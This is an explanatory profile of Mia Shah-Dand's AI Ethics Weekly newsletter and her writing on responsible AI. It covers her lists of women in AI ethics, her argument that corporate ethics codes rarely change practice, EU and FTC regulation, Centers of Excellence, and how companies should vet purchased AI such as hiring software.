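# Mia Shah-Dand's AI Ethics Weekly newsletter and writing on responsible AI

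## Lighthouse3, AI Ethics Weekly and Shah-Dand's other publications

Mia Shah-Dand runs Lighthouse3, a firm that advises large organisations on adopting new technology. She also founded Women in AI Ethics, an initiative that publishes an annual list of women who work on AI ethics. Since 2018 she has written about how companies build, buy and govern AI, mostly on the two organisations' websites, and Lighthouse3 has published a newsletter, AI Ethics Weekly. Her early pieces appeared under the name Mia Dand. Lighthouse3 switched to "Mia Shah-Dand" in its write-ups of her online interviews between April and May 2020.

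AI ethics is the study and practice of identifying and preventing harms from AI. Responsible AI is the managerial side of this work and covers the policies, roles and checks by which an organisation tries to build or use AI without causing harm. Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes in an automated system that disadvantage some groups. In DeepDive's *AI Ethics*, an interview tied to the 2025 DeepFest conference, Shah-Dand gave the well-known example of MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini's finding that commercial facial recognition systems were less accurate for dark-skinned women.

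Shah-Dand does not always keep the first two terms apart. Introducing her 2018 list for Lighthouse3, she treated "Ethics in AI or Responsible AI" as one broad discipline, with questions running from racial and gender inequity to whether robots should have rights. Lighthouse3's *About the Open directory of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™* later divided the field into six areas:

- the safety of commercial autonomous systems
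- digital and physical safety, which covers deepfakes, bots and autonomous weapons
- the fairness and accountability of models
- privacy and data rights
- the effect of automation on people's roles, rights and relationships
- society and sustainability, including AI's environmental impact

The areas overlap on purpose. Automation, for example, raises questions about how a system behaves and about the workers who lose their jobs to it. This definition of AI ethics includes much that other people would class as computer security, labour policy or environmental policy, so a newsletter on the subject may also cover doorbells.

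### From social media to AI

Shah-Dand spent the first part of her career on marketing data and social media. According to The Org's career profile *Mia Shah-Dand*, she analysed the performance of marketing programmes at eBay, directed digital and social media analytics at the security software company Symantec, and led the online community support team for major products at Google. At HP she was senior manager of digital strategy and governance, where she set up the company's first Center of Excellence for social media and digital analytics. A Center of Excellence is a central team that sets standards and shares expertise across a large organisation's divisions. In 2019 she proposed the same structure for ethical AI.

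Other habits of thought also predate her interest in AI. Social Media Today's author page, *Mia Dand*, lists eleven articles from 2010 and 2011, including a guide to social media governance and a piece on the "myth" of the social media expert. A few years later she told the marketing magazine CMO that companies should settle their business objectives first, then people and process, and choose technology last. In CMO's *Functional silos are stopping marketers from capitalising on social data*, she warned that without agreement across the organisation "your strategy is just a piece of paper". Her 2018 essay on why corporate AI ethics was all talk makes a similar point about ethics principles. Her experience is most relevant to claims like these, about how big companies adopt or fail to adopt new practices, and less relevant to how AI models work.

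The Org dates Shah-Dand's leadership of Lighthouse3 from February 2014. The firm works with mid-sized and large companies in technology, financial services and cybersecurity. Lighthouse3 says it trains their staff, helps them choose vendors, and runs workshops, especially for people in human resources, finance, risk, compliance and legal departments. In the DeepDive interview, Shah-Dand said the firm had advised large organisations on the responsible and ethical use of emerging technologies "for over a decade". The firm is that old, but in its early years both CMO and Social Media Today described a business built around social media, and the oldest AI ethics piece in Lighthouse3's list of posts dates from February 2018.

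### The list of 100 women

The oldest piece, Lighthouse3's *12 Amazing Women in AI and Ethics to Follow in 2018* (2018), profiled twelve women for Women's History Month, beginning with Buolamwini. Three of them worked at Microsoft, one at Accenture and one at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, so from the start Shah-Dand counted people inside the companies she would soon criticise as AI ethics experts. Readers pointed out omissions, and on 29 October 2018 she published a longer list, "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", after asking people in the field to nominate their peers.

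Shah-Dand required each person on the list to identify as a woman, focus primarily on the ethics of AI, and actively promote ethical or responsible AI, either personally or through an organisation. Women could nominate themselves. She wrote that it was "by no means a complete list", and she listed the names alphabetically by first name, without ranking them.

Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) describes how conference organisers and hiring managers, when asked about their all-male line-ups, replied that they did not know any qualified women. The list was meant to make that reply hard to defend by publicly naming a hundred. Women in AI Ethics acknowledges in the report that lists are prone to self-selection bias and out of date on the day they appear, and that organisers tended to ask for introductions to the same few famous people. To address these problems, it now picks 100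 new names each year and keeps a free online directory of women and non-binary people, which launched in 2020 and had more than 900 entries by 2023.

Lighthouse3 helped pay for all this, along with donors and ticket buyers. Later funders and sponsors included the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, Mozilla Foundation, Microsoft, and the AI software companies Dataiku and Fiddler AI. Shah-Dand sells advice to the technology industry she writes about and has taken sponsorship from it. She has seen how such companies work, but she also benefits commercially if they decide they need outside help with responsible AI.

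### AI Ethics Weekly

AI Ethics Weekly was Lighthouse3's email digest of AI news. By April 2022 it went out on Fridays. Lighthouse3 gave the delivery day as Tuesday in an undated round-up, probably an earlier issue of the same newsletter, and as Monday in another.

The newsletter's start and end dates are unclear. The newest item in Lighthouse3's list of posts is an issue from April 2022. The technology blogger Brendan Tierney (2023) still listed AI Ethics Weekly as a "weekly recap of top stories" in *Newsletters on AI Ethics* in October of that year, but the listing does not prove that new issues were still going out.

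The two undated round-ups give each story a headline, a passage quoted from the article, a link, and a "h/t" (hat tip) to whoever pointed it out. One opens with a story about four Black women working against biased algorithms, followed by an article on AI's threat to democracy. The other opens with lawyers in unemployment fraud cases who wanted their state to review its use of AI, and then turns to Facebook. There is almost no commentary. The hat tips go to Sherrell Dorsey, Hessie Jones, Meredith Whittaker and Maria Luciana Axente, the last three of whom were among the women Shah-Dand promoted in her 2018 list.

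The issue of 22 April 2022 is very different, with links placed in running prose that also expresses opinions. Lighthouse3 (2022) posted part of it under the heading "A New Colonial World Order". It opens with a complaint that authorities were "recklessly" abandoning pandemic mask mandates while cases surged, and then turns to AI.

The next paragraph begins "Privacy is dead" and gives three pieces of evidence in a single sentence: Consumer Reports had found that video doorbells can record audio from 20 to 25 feet away (six to eight metres), schools were using AI from the chipmaker Intel to monitor students' emotions on Zoom, and democracies were spying on their own citizens. Moving from the front door to the classroom to the state makes three separate stories look like one trend. This is good editing for a busy reader, but it obscures some differences. A microphone with a longer range than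 its owner expects is a design and disclosure problem. Software that infers a child's feelings from a video call also raises the question of whether it can do so accurately, which the issue does not discuss. State spying on citizens is a matter of law and political power, and may involve no AI.

Lighthouse3 uses "on the other hand" to introduce an article about how engineers at Apple see privacy. It is the only item in the paragraph from inside a technology company, and the only one that balances the others. Lighthouse3 says the article "offers insights" but doesn't describe them. It does warn readers about the paywall, which fits Shah-Dand's complaint elsewhere that AI hype is free while credible information costs money.

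The last paragraph gives the most room to a single source, a series in MIT Technology Review on "AI colonialism". The series draws parallels between AI development and the colonial past by looking at communities that the technology has changed. Its first article concerns private surveillance in South Africa, which Lighthouse3 describes as "fueling a digital apartheid". The second is about data labelling in Venezuela, the low-paid work of tagging material that AI systems learn from. Lighthouse3 calls the story "horrific" but quotes a more mixed passage, in which the work is a lifeline for people with no other options but also leaves them open to exploitation as firms compete to offer Silicon Valley ever cheaper services. The issue takes its title from this paragraph, not from the privacy stories before it.

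Five of the six AI items concern privacy or surveillance, and the sixth concerns labour. None is about biased models or how companies should govern AI, the subjects of Shah-Dand's best-known essays. This may only reflect one week's news, and parts of three issues are far too few to establish what the newsletter covered over the years. The text is unsigned, so it can be attributed to Lighthouse3 but only by inference to Shah-Dand, although its impatient tone is familiar from pieces she signed.

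### Explainers, chats and essays

Lighthouse3 also took a slower approach to the news in a post headed "Today in Ethics of AI/ML" on 10 April 2019, which covered a single story and set out what happened, what it means, and what the bottom line is. The story was Bloomberg's report that Amazon workers listened to recordings from the company's Echo speakers to improve its speech software. Lighthouse3's *It's not your imagination. Amazon employees are listening to your private conversations* (2019) explains that it is common for a person to step in where the machine fails to understand, a practice engineers call "human-in-the-loop", though most customers did not know about it.

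The post gives Amazon's defence, that staff reviewed only a small sample and that safeguards kept speakers from being identifiable, but also cites an earlier Intercept report that employees at Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, had been labelling customers' videos by hand. It then raises a harder problem, that workers who heard what they took to be a sexual assault could not report it because company policy forbade them to interfere. The post does not resolve the conflict between more privacy, which would mean fewer people listening, and a duty to report crimes, which requires someone to listen. It finds little legal precedent to stop Amazon and predicts that public anger would lead to revised fine print and "vehement assurances". Unlike the one-line items of April 2022, the post's three short answers leave room for a company's side and a real dilemma.

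From 2019 Shah-Dand also interviewed guests on Twitter, roughly once a month, and Lighthouse3 posted the interviews. Axente, who worked on AI at the accountancy firm PwC, discussed "AI for good". In early 2020 Shah-Dand interviewed the anthropologist Caitlin McDonald about moving from talk to action, Brandie Nonnecke about deepfakes, Dagmar Monett about myths about AI, and Alice Xiang about China. She tended to open with a beginner's question, such as what deepfakes are or why ethics in AI matters, and let the guest explain.

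A parallel series of book chats ran in 2020. Sasha Costanza-Chock discussed *Design Justice* in April, followed by Meredith Broussard on *Artificial Unintelligence* in May, Safiya Noble on *Algorithms of Oppression* in June, and Virginia Eubanks on *Automating Inequality* in September. Noble's book is about racism in search engines, and Eubanks's is about automated systems that profile and punish poor people. These guests are scholars of society and technology more than builders of AI, and Shah-Dand's later arguments about bias rely on the kind of evidence they use. Five of the nine guests across the two series had appeared on her 2018 list. The chats gave those women a larger platform, as she intended, but she met few opponents there.

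Her longer essays appeared on Lighthouse3's site, on Medium, and increasingly on the Women in AI Ethics blog. Much of that blog consists of other women's career stories, more than 40 by June 2023, and some posts are event notices. Shah-Dand's contributions include a September 2023 essay on which humans matter in responsible AI and a post, dated January 2024 by Women in AI Ethics, about the sudden increase in people calling themselves AI ethicists.

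*I am giving up*, a Women in AI Ethics post from spring 2024, is an April Fools' joke. In it, Shah-Dand announces that she is stepping down and handing the initiative to "a well-rested cis white man". The ideal candidate can find "a comfortable middle ground on all ethical issues", and an AI agent will handle any concerns. The postscript wishes everyone a happy April 1, and Shah-Dand did not resign. The post also makes a serious complaint about unpaid work and about who gets funding, and it shows how readily she uses mockery to make a case that another consultant would make in a white paper.

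The audience for this work was modest. Women in AI Ethics counted more than 28,000 views across some 55 stories and articles between 2018 and 2023, or around 500 each. More than 3,000 people attended its events. Any influence the work had probably came more from reaching conference organisers, recruiters and people already in the field than from the size of its audience.

### The Substack newsletter

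Women in AI Ethics has its own Substack newsletter, with the tagline "Beyond the AI Hype". It advertises practical tips on protecting yourself and your community from the harms of AI. The newsletter database Reletter lists 85 issues and credits the curation to "Mia Shah-Dand & team".

The recent titles that Reletter lists are more combative than that description. One accuses Substack, which hosts the newsletter, of protecting hate speech while censoring posts against it. Another answers a reader who emailed to object to a satirical piece about AI influencers behaving unethically; the editors wrote that the complaint "had the opposite effect". A third is a question about why being a woman should matter to one's work. Judging by these titles, the editors argue with people in AI ethics as well as with technology companies, and they now regularly use satire, as they did in the April Fools' post.

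It is unclear whether the Substack newsletter replaced AI Ethics Weekly. Lighthouse3 published AI Ethics Weekly, while Women in AI Ethics publishes the Substack newsletter. Their purposes also differ. AI Ethics Weekly mainly passed on other people's reporting, while the Substack newsletter, judging by those few titles, gives more space to its editors' own quarrels.

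## Why corporate AI ethics principles rarely change practice

Shah-Dand first set out her complaint about corporate AI ethics in *6 Reasons AI Ethics in Corporations is All Talk and No Action*, which Lighthouse3 published on 28 September 2018. Companies had begun to announce AI ethics codes, and she wanted to explain why they changed so little. The essay appeared under the site administrator's name, but it ends with her Twitter handle, @MiaD.

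Shah-Dand's subject is the principles-practice gap, the difference between the ethics principles a company publishes and what it does when it builds, buys or sells AI. Ethics washing, a more serious charge, means using ethics statements or boards to look responsible without changing conduct. In Carnegie Council's *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach describe it as giving people false reassurance about ethical problems to justify pressing ahead.

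A company can have a principles-practice gap without engaging in ethics washing. A bank would have such a gap if its executives sincerely promised to lend fairly but nobody gave the team building the credit model the time or data to compare its results by race. It would be ethics washing if the executives advertised the promise to keep regulators away and never intended to check. The two banks would look much the same from outside, but the sincere one would need staff time and procedures, while the other would need someone to force it to check.

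Shah-Dand's essay carries a picture of a greedy billionaire, but the people she describes are mostly busy and short-sighted, not dishonest. She gives six reasons for the gap:

1. Ethics brings no prestige. Attention and money go to new projects that bring in revenue. Nobody wins a promotion for averting a crisis decades away, and companies leave ethics to an "expert committee" whose advice may go nowhere.
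2. Speed wins. When Shah-Dand was new at a leading technology company, a senior leader told her to "Run as fast as you can." She expects most employees to skip ethics unless the company requires it or builds it into its processes.
3. Chief executives leave. She cites a median tenure of five years at large companies. In that time they must please Wall Street, and they can leave the consequences of questionable practices to a successor.
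4. Debate swings between oversimplification and paranoia. Some people trust well-meaning technologists to solve everything, while others exaggerate the risks until no solution seems good enough.
5. Incentives and penalties are weak. The main reward for ethical conduct is a "warm, fuzzy feeling", and she doubted that American politicians would agree on meaningful regulation.
6. Codes give direction without instructions. She quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then head of responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, who called them "more directional than prescriptive". Even well-led companies lack people who understand the risks and know what to do about them.

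Prestige, speed, short tenures and weak penalties all concern incentives. Employees do what their company rewards or requires, and companies neither reward nor require ethics work, so a company that publishes a code and does nothing else will not change its products. The polarised debate and the lack of instructions are separate problems that would remain even if a company fixed its incentives.

The point about chief executives is the weakest of the six, because it assumes that the harm appears after they have left. Buolamwini had found errors in facial recognition systems that companies were already selling, and five years is long enough for such a scandal to affect the chief executive in charge. Short tenures are a better explanation for why companies neglect harms that develop slowly.

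### Inside the companies

The best evidence that employees follow rewards and requirements comes from Stanford University. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, which ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They summarised the results for policymakers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023).

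The interviewees, who appear under pseudonyms, mostly found their colleagues friendly. Trouble started when their advice might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, so an ethics worker who wanted a team to relabel a flawed dataset might have to persuade a manager to pay for it. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when the deadline was close. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage.

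Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by throttling it, but he never saw any. Someone once advised Dave, who worked on trust and safety, that everything would change if a chief executive made ethics one of the company's main metrics. These accounts support what Shah-Dand wrote about prestige and speed.

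The interviews also revealed a cause she missed. Companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics workers lost the contacts they relied on and the record of what others had already tried. James had three bosses in three months, far less stability than five years under one chief executive.

Ali and colleagues explain the pattern as "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations. In one kind, a company has a policy and staff ignore it. In another, staff carry out the policy but it has little effect on the result, as when a company trains everyone in fairness and its products stay as unfair as before. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for the second kind, partly because outcomes such as fairness are hard to measure. Shah-Dand's contrast between talk and action leaves out this second kind, in which a company can act on its code, at some expense, without changing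 anything that matters to the people its products affect.

On the other hand, some employees do ethics work that nobody rewards or requires. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to speak up whenever she saw something terrible. Kate made more progress by rarely using the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offering to help teams make a better product. Such efforts sometimes worked, depending on who was on the product team, which is why Ali and colleagues find ethics washing too simple an explanation. But the employees bore the risk as individuals. Dave left one company because he expected to end up as its whistleblower, with no protection.

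The study has clear limits. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. One person did all the interviews, and one of the four authors worked at Google. The policy summary describes all 25 interviewees as AI ethics practitioners, although four worked in machine learning without that focus. One of these, a director called Siva, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because small teams could not audit every product and each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He said ethics problems rarely surfaced around launches because the company was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. The study includes few people like Siva who work outside ethics, and ethics workers have their own reasons to blame a lack of support. The researchers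 also did not compare these companies with any that reward ethics work. The interviews make Shah-Dand's account of incentives believable, but they do not show how much the products would improve if incentives were better.

### Do companies reward or require ethics work?

Shah-Dand's other premise, that companies neither reward nor require ethics work, was too sweeping even in 2018. Accenture's *Organizations Are Gearing Up for More Ethical and Responsible Use* (2018), a survey of 305 business leaders which she herself cited, found that 63% of organisations using AI had an ethics committee to review it and 70% gave their technologists ethics training. However, as she pointed out, such a committee may have no power.

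Since then employers have looked for more people with these skills. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 4.5 million American advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. The study, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the share asking for ethics or governance skills rose from about 6% to about 10%. By the early 2020s, more than 100,000 advertisements a year asked for these skills. Demand for them held up in 2023, when the total number of AI advertisements fell almost to its 2018 level.

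So companies do pay for some of this work. It is harder to say how much of it is ethics in Shah-Dand's sense, because the search terms included "compliance" and "risk management", and most of the jobs were not specialist ethics posts. Job advertisements also show which skills employers want, but not whether the people they hire can stop a launch. Many of the Stanford interviewees had jobs in responsible AI but lacked authority.

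Finance and insurance, which Wiese and colleagues describe as highly regulated, had the highest share of such advertisements. This fits Shah-Dand's argument, since employers seem most willing to pay for ethics and governance where someone outside the company already demands it. But banks may also want these skills because they manage a lot of risk.

### Are the principles useless?

Shah-Dand thought a code was not enough. The media scholar Luke Munn (2022) goes further in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, arguing that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" can describe almost anything; even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. They are isolated because engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry that ignores it. They are toothless because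 there is no penalty for breaking them.

Munn's best evidence is an experiment by McNamara and colleagues with software engineering students and professional developers. Some were explicitly told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. Their answers did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing Shah-Dand's conclusion directly, though managers might enforce a company's code in a way they don't enforce a professional body's. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics was important but said their development work took no account of it.

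He concludes that principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. He would prefer broader work on power and injustice, and narrower technical work such as audits and standard documents that record where a dataset came from.

Defenders of ethical guidelines reply that Munn is blaming the guidelines for the lack of laws or contracts to enforce them. Many manufacturers certify their own products for the European CE safety mark, and the system works because legal standards back the label. Defenders also point out that many guidelines already call for the transparency and auditing that Munn recommends.

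They also have a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. Suppose 30% of one group of borrowers will default on their loans and 10% of another. Unless the lender can predict defaults perfectly, no risk score can correspond to the same chance of default in both groups and also have the same rates of false positives and false negatives in both. The lender has to choose between these two reasonable ideas of fairness, and the better choice may differ between lending and, say, policing. A broad principle leaves room for that choice, and a good guideline then requires the developer to make it, give reasons and tell the people affected.

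Munn's "useless" is therefore too strong. He doesn't show that the money spent on principles would otherwise have gone to audits, and companies can ignore audits too. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock (one of Shah-Dand's book-chat guests) and others, in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that were never implemented. But the defence of guidelines includes the concession that enforcement must come from elsewhere, which is enough to support Shah-Dand's argument.

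### Regulation after 2018

Shah-Dand believed that governments could "nudge" companies towards ethical policies, and gave Britain some credit for trying. But she wrote that meaningful regulation was unlikely to win bipartisan support because views on ethics varied so much with party affiliation.

The Stanford interviewees shared her belief that regulation could work. They told Ali and colleagues it would make leaders take responsible AI seriously, especially if it carried fines. Clear rules would also help with daily decisions. When one interviewee recommended fairness tools to engineers, they asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and he had no answer. But Ali and colleagues warn that legislators could do harm by setting universal thresholds or making every platform collect demographic data about its users.

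The European Union has since passed the kind of law Shah-Dand thought unlikely at home. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the bans took effect in February 2025, the chapter on penalties in August 2025, and most of the remaining rules in August 2026.

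An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected, but cautions companies against treating the delay as a broad pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a concern quite different from Shah-Dand's.

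For now, someone who works on ethics at a company selling recruitment software can show the boss the date the EU's high-risk rules take effect, but not yet a fine under them. The date moved because detailed technical standards were late. The EU had asked two standards bodies to write them, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Shah-Dand's complaint about directions without instructions applies here too, because the law set penalties before companies knew exactly what they had to do.

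In the United States, the pressure has come from an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The subpoenas do not mean that the FTC has found either company broke the law.

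Neither development refutes Shah-Dand's prediction, because the EU did not need votes from Democrats and Republicans and the FTC did not need a new law. But they show that she considered too few sources of regulation. American companies that sell AI in Europe have to follow the European rules, and an agency can apply old consumer law to new products.

Consumer law could give published principles some legal force. If a company misleads customers about its safeguards, its promises can become evidence against it. That would give executives a reason to make sure engineers follow the code, or to publish a vaguer one.

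### The essay's remedies

Shah-Dand's advice is weaker than her diagnosis. None of her six remedies changes anyone's pay or chances of promotion, and only one clearly changes what a company requires before it releases a product.

She first proposes executive briefings. A briefing might lead a chief executive to change the company's targets, but she attributes inaction to executives answering to Wall Street, which a briefing would not change. To support the idea, she cites the survey that Accenture commissioned with the software company SAS and the chipmaker Intel. Among organisations that called their AI projects successful, 92% trained technologists in ethics, compared with 48% of the others.

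This correlation doesn't show that ethics training makes AI projects succeed. SAS, Accenture and Intel's *AI Momentum, Maturity & Models for Success* shows that the successful group was also more likely to review AI output at least weekly (74% against 33%) and to give data analytics a major role (79% against 14%). Well-run or wealthy companies may simply do more of everything. Respondents rated their own success by AI's effect on their operations, not by whether it treated people fairly. More than half said they had never had to rethink or override an entire AI system, which Intel's chief data scientist for the Americas took as a sign of poor oversight. The training was also for technologists, so it is weak evidence for briefing executives.

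She next suggests building an AI code on the company's existing values, as long as it covers fairness, accountability and transparency. This saves time and may make the code more familiar to staff, much as Kate's talk of better products did. But it doesn't change incentives, and Munn considers words like "fairness" and "transparency" empty.

Shah-Dand also wants companies to include AI ethics in the training of new employees, an idea she takes from Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Her own experience suggests why this is difficult. When she was a new employee, a senior leader told her to run as fast as she could, and a morning of ethics training would have had to compete with that instruction. Training does help with the shortage of skills, and the law can require it. According to the law firm CMS, the AI Act's rules on AI literacy became enforceable in February 2025.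 But teaching employees how AI works doesn't give them permission to delay a launch.

The most promising remedy is to have one team build an algorithm and another test it, as Shah-Dand says a leading financial institution does. Its success depends on whether the testers can block a release, which would give developers a practical reason to think about bias early. Shah-Dand doesn't say whether the institution's testers had that power. She also overstates the benefit when she writes that separate testing lets the organisation "eliminate" unconscious bias from developers, since testers can share the developers' assumptions and may well use the same flawed data. Her later proposal for a Center of Excellence deals more directly with who should hold authority.

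Including ethicists, philosophers, privacy advocates and users in the discussion could reveal problems that technologists miss, but the company might not act on them. Munn gives the example of the outside advisory council that Google announced in 2019, which would have reviewed the company's AI projects without the power to veto them.

Finally, Shah-Dand asks companies to support outside organisations working on responsible AI and follow their expert advice. Such groups can change incentives by making bad conduct embarrassing. Ali and colleagues trace much of the early activity, including the published principles and the hiring of social scientists, to public pressure on technology companies. But that pressure works best on what outsiders can see, and a set of principles is much more visible to them than a decision to skip a fairness test the week before a launch.

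## How a company should organise responsible AI

In her 2018 essay, Shah-Dand left open who inside a company should be in charge of AI ethics. In a 2019 essay on Lighthouse3's website, she wrote that a global company should set up a Center of Excellence for ethical AI. Technology companies had been announcing ethics councils and boards, and some of these bodies had already collapsed because they had no clear mission or mandate. She called many of the companies' efforts "thinly veiled PR attempts at damage control".

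Shah-Dand proposed a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a central team coordinates ethics work across all divisions. Companies were already organising AI development this way. She cited a survey, reported in Harvard Business Review, in which 37% of executives at large American firms using AI said they had set up a central group for it. She doubted that small gestures on ethics could keep pace with such large teams and budgets.

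She gives the center four jobs. It should take ethics beyond the data and engineering departments, because AI also changes customer service and leaves human resources to deal with lost jobs. It should connect people who rarely cooperate. Engineers had often told her that their only goal was to deliver on time and that ethics was someone else's problem. It should keep up with research, threats and regulation. It should also share standards and good practice. If a bank's mortgage team found that postcodes revealed applicants' race, the center could warn the credit card team before it made the same mistake.

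Shah-Dand concedes that such centers have a mixed record and gives three reasons. The first is culture. Companies swing between centralising and decentralising, and ambitious managers don't like to share budgets and staff. The second is lack of diversity, because managers hire people like themselves. Her example is Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which had just opened with a faculty that she thought contradicted its talk of diversity. The third is lack of skill. The center's leader has to understand the ethics, turn research into working practices, and negotiate with colleagues around the world.

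A company can hire a better leader or a more varied team, but culture is harder to fix. The Stanford interviewees kept losing their contacts to reorganisations, which shows how quickly a company could undo a center too. Culture was still a problem six years later, when Women in AI Ethics' *From Talk to Practice* (2025), the announcement of a webinar with IBM's Stacy Hobson, named company culture and business processes as the two main difficulties in putting AI ethics into practice.

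### Who can stop a product?

An advisory board usually consists of outsiders who meet occasionally and comment on whatever the company shows them. The staff of a Center of Excellence work on the subject every day and know the product teams, so they have much better information, but not necessarily more power. None of the four jobs includes refusing a launch, and the leader Shah-Dand describes, who influences and manages expectations, sounds like someone who has to persuade because they can't give orders.

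The center can only stop a product it knows about, so the company would have to forbid divisions to launch or buy AI without the center's approval. A refusal would have to stand unless an executive with no stake in the product's revenue overruled it. The center would also need its own budget, because it would find it hard to refuse divisions that funded it.

Shah-Dand wanted the center to build "bridges not moats", but engineers may avoid a team that can block their work. The center also could not examine everything, as the director Siva said of his own company's fairness team. One solution is for staff in each division to help product teams meet the center's standards, while the center would use its veto only for systems that can deprive someone of a job or a loan, or put them in danger.

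By September 2024 Shah-Dand's idea of the center had changed. In *Let's talk AI ethics*, an episode of Schneider Electric's podcast, she said she set up centers for global clients to collect ideas for using new technology, test them and spread the successful ones across the company. A single team would now both promote AI and do the work of the ethics center, which in 2019 was a counterweight to the team promoting AI. This brings ethics in early, when advice is easiest to follow, but a team that is praised for deploying AI has a reason to approve it.

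She describes the work as "slowing people down so that they can run faster". A division can adopt a tool sooner if the center has already vetted it. She also worried about "shadow IT", tools that departments adopt on their own without governance. Women in AI Ethics' *AI & Digital Safety* (2025), the announcement of a webinar she hosted, cites a study that found sensitive data in 8.5% of the tens of thousands of prompts employees sent to AI tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. The study comes from Harmonic Security, which sells protection against such leaks. A center could give staff a safer tool, but if approval takes months, they will probably keep using the unsafe one.

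### A product like any other

In the podcast Shah-Dand also argued that AI should be subject to the same rules as any other product. Societies have already written many protections, such as civil rights and child safety, into laws and codes of conduct, and companies shouldn't replace these with their own rules. AI seems to deserve an exception only because vendors present it as magic, but a customer harmed by a product is harmed just as much whether or not it contains AI.

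Shah-Dand asked the host whether she would buy a car without a seat belt or airbags. Shah-Dand thinks AI vendors sell the equivalent when they release biased and inaccurate products, call the errors "hallucinations", and leave customers to cope. Software companies used to label unfinished products as alpha or beta versions and let people test them.

The seat belt comparison is a good argument against the idea that novelty excuses poor safety. But car buyers can take seat belts for granted because the law requires manufacturers to fit them and buyers can see whether they are there. People buying software can't check its accuracy by looking, and there is often no agreed standard for how accurate it must be.

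A more serious objection is that AI is too unlike other products for the usual checks to work. Hickok (2024), in *From Trustworthy AI Principles to Public Procurement Practices*, warns governments that AI is not traditional software and that traditional purchasing processes are insufficient for it. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public purchasing professionals in several countries for the book, according to Hindi (2024) in *UMSI lecturer Merve Hickok publishes new book on dangers of AI*.

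General-purpose models are hard to test because employees can use them for very different tasks. The same chatbot may summarise a meeting and rank job applicants, and doing the first well is little evidence of how it will treat the applicants. The vendor can also change the model after the sale, so the results of a test in March may not hold in June.

Shah-Dand advises companies to start with their existing policies on data privacy and compliance, look for gaps, and keep measuring whether the product performs as expected. She says a large company without such policies has an organisational problem before it has an AI problem. On this reading, "like any other product" means that a company has the same duties for AI as for its other products, but can use new tests to meet them. Lifts and medicines, for example, must both be safe but are inspected differently. Hickok's objection then applies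 only to companies that stop at their existing policies.

Finding the gaps still takes knowledge of AI. A privacy policy written for customer databases may not mention what employees type into a chatbot. Buyers have more help with this than they had in 2024. A guest on a podcast by NASPO (2025), the association of American state purchasing officials, described a new standard from the engineering body IEEE for buying AI and automated decision systems, with six processes and more than 26 tools.

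A contract can cover changes to an AI product after purchase. *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of university course notes, recommends that the contract set accuracy targets and require the vendor to give notice and have the product certified again after a major model change. The buyer should also have the right to return to the earlier version. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor.

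### Buying hiring software

Shah-Dand first asks whether the technology serves a business goal. A retailer that wants software to shortlist job applicants needs a goal other than using AI, such as halving the time recruiters spend on each vacancy without losing good applicants. The retailer can check later whether it has met that goal. A panellist at a Responsible AI Institute event in May 2024 also put the business need first, followed by questions to vendors about risk.

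The retailer should next ask where the vendor got the data it used to build the system, whether people consented, and whether any of the data is private or biased. It should also ask what the vendor will do with the applicants' CVs. Shah-Dand expects vendors to be unhelpful, since describing a product's harms makes it harder to sell. The retailer should therefore ask before it signs, while it can still choose another vendor.

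Shah-Dand wants lawyers involved from the beginning, because companies usually bring them in only when something has gone wrong. She also wants to include human resources, recruiters, and risk and compliance staff. Recruiters may know, for instance, that good shop managers often have gaps in their employment history, which software might count against them.

Then the retailer sets a pass mark and tests the product. In Shah-Dand's example, the vendor promises 90% accuracy and the buyer measures 75%, which she calls unacceptable. On 1,000 applications, the software would make 250 mistakes instead of 100. A test on 100 randomly chosen applications would be enough to reject the vendor's figure for this retailer, because software that was 90% accurate would almost never score as low as 75%. But the same test couldn't rule out a true accuracy of 80%, another pass mark she mentions. The retailer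 would need more than 1,500 applications to measure accuracy to within two percentage points.

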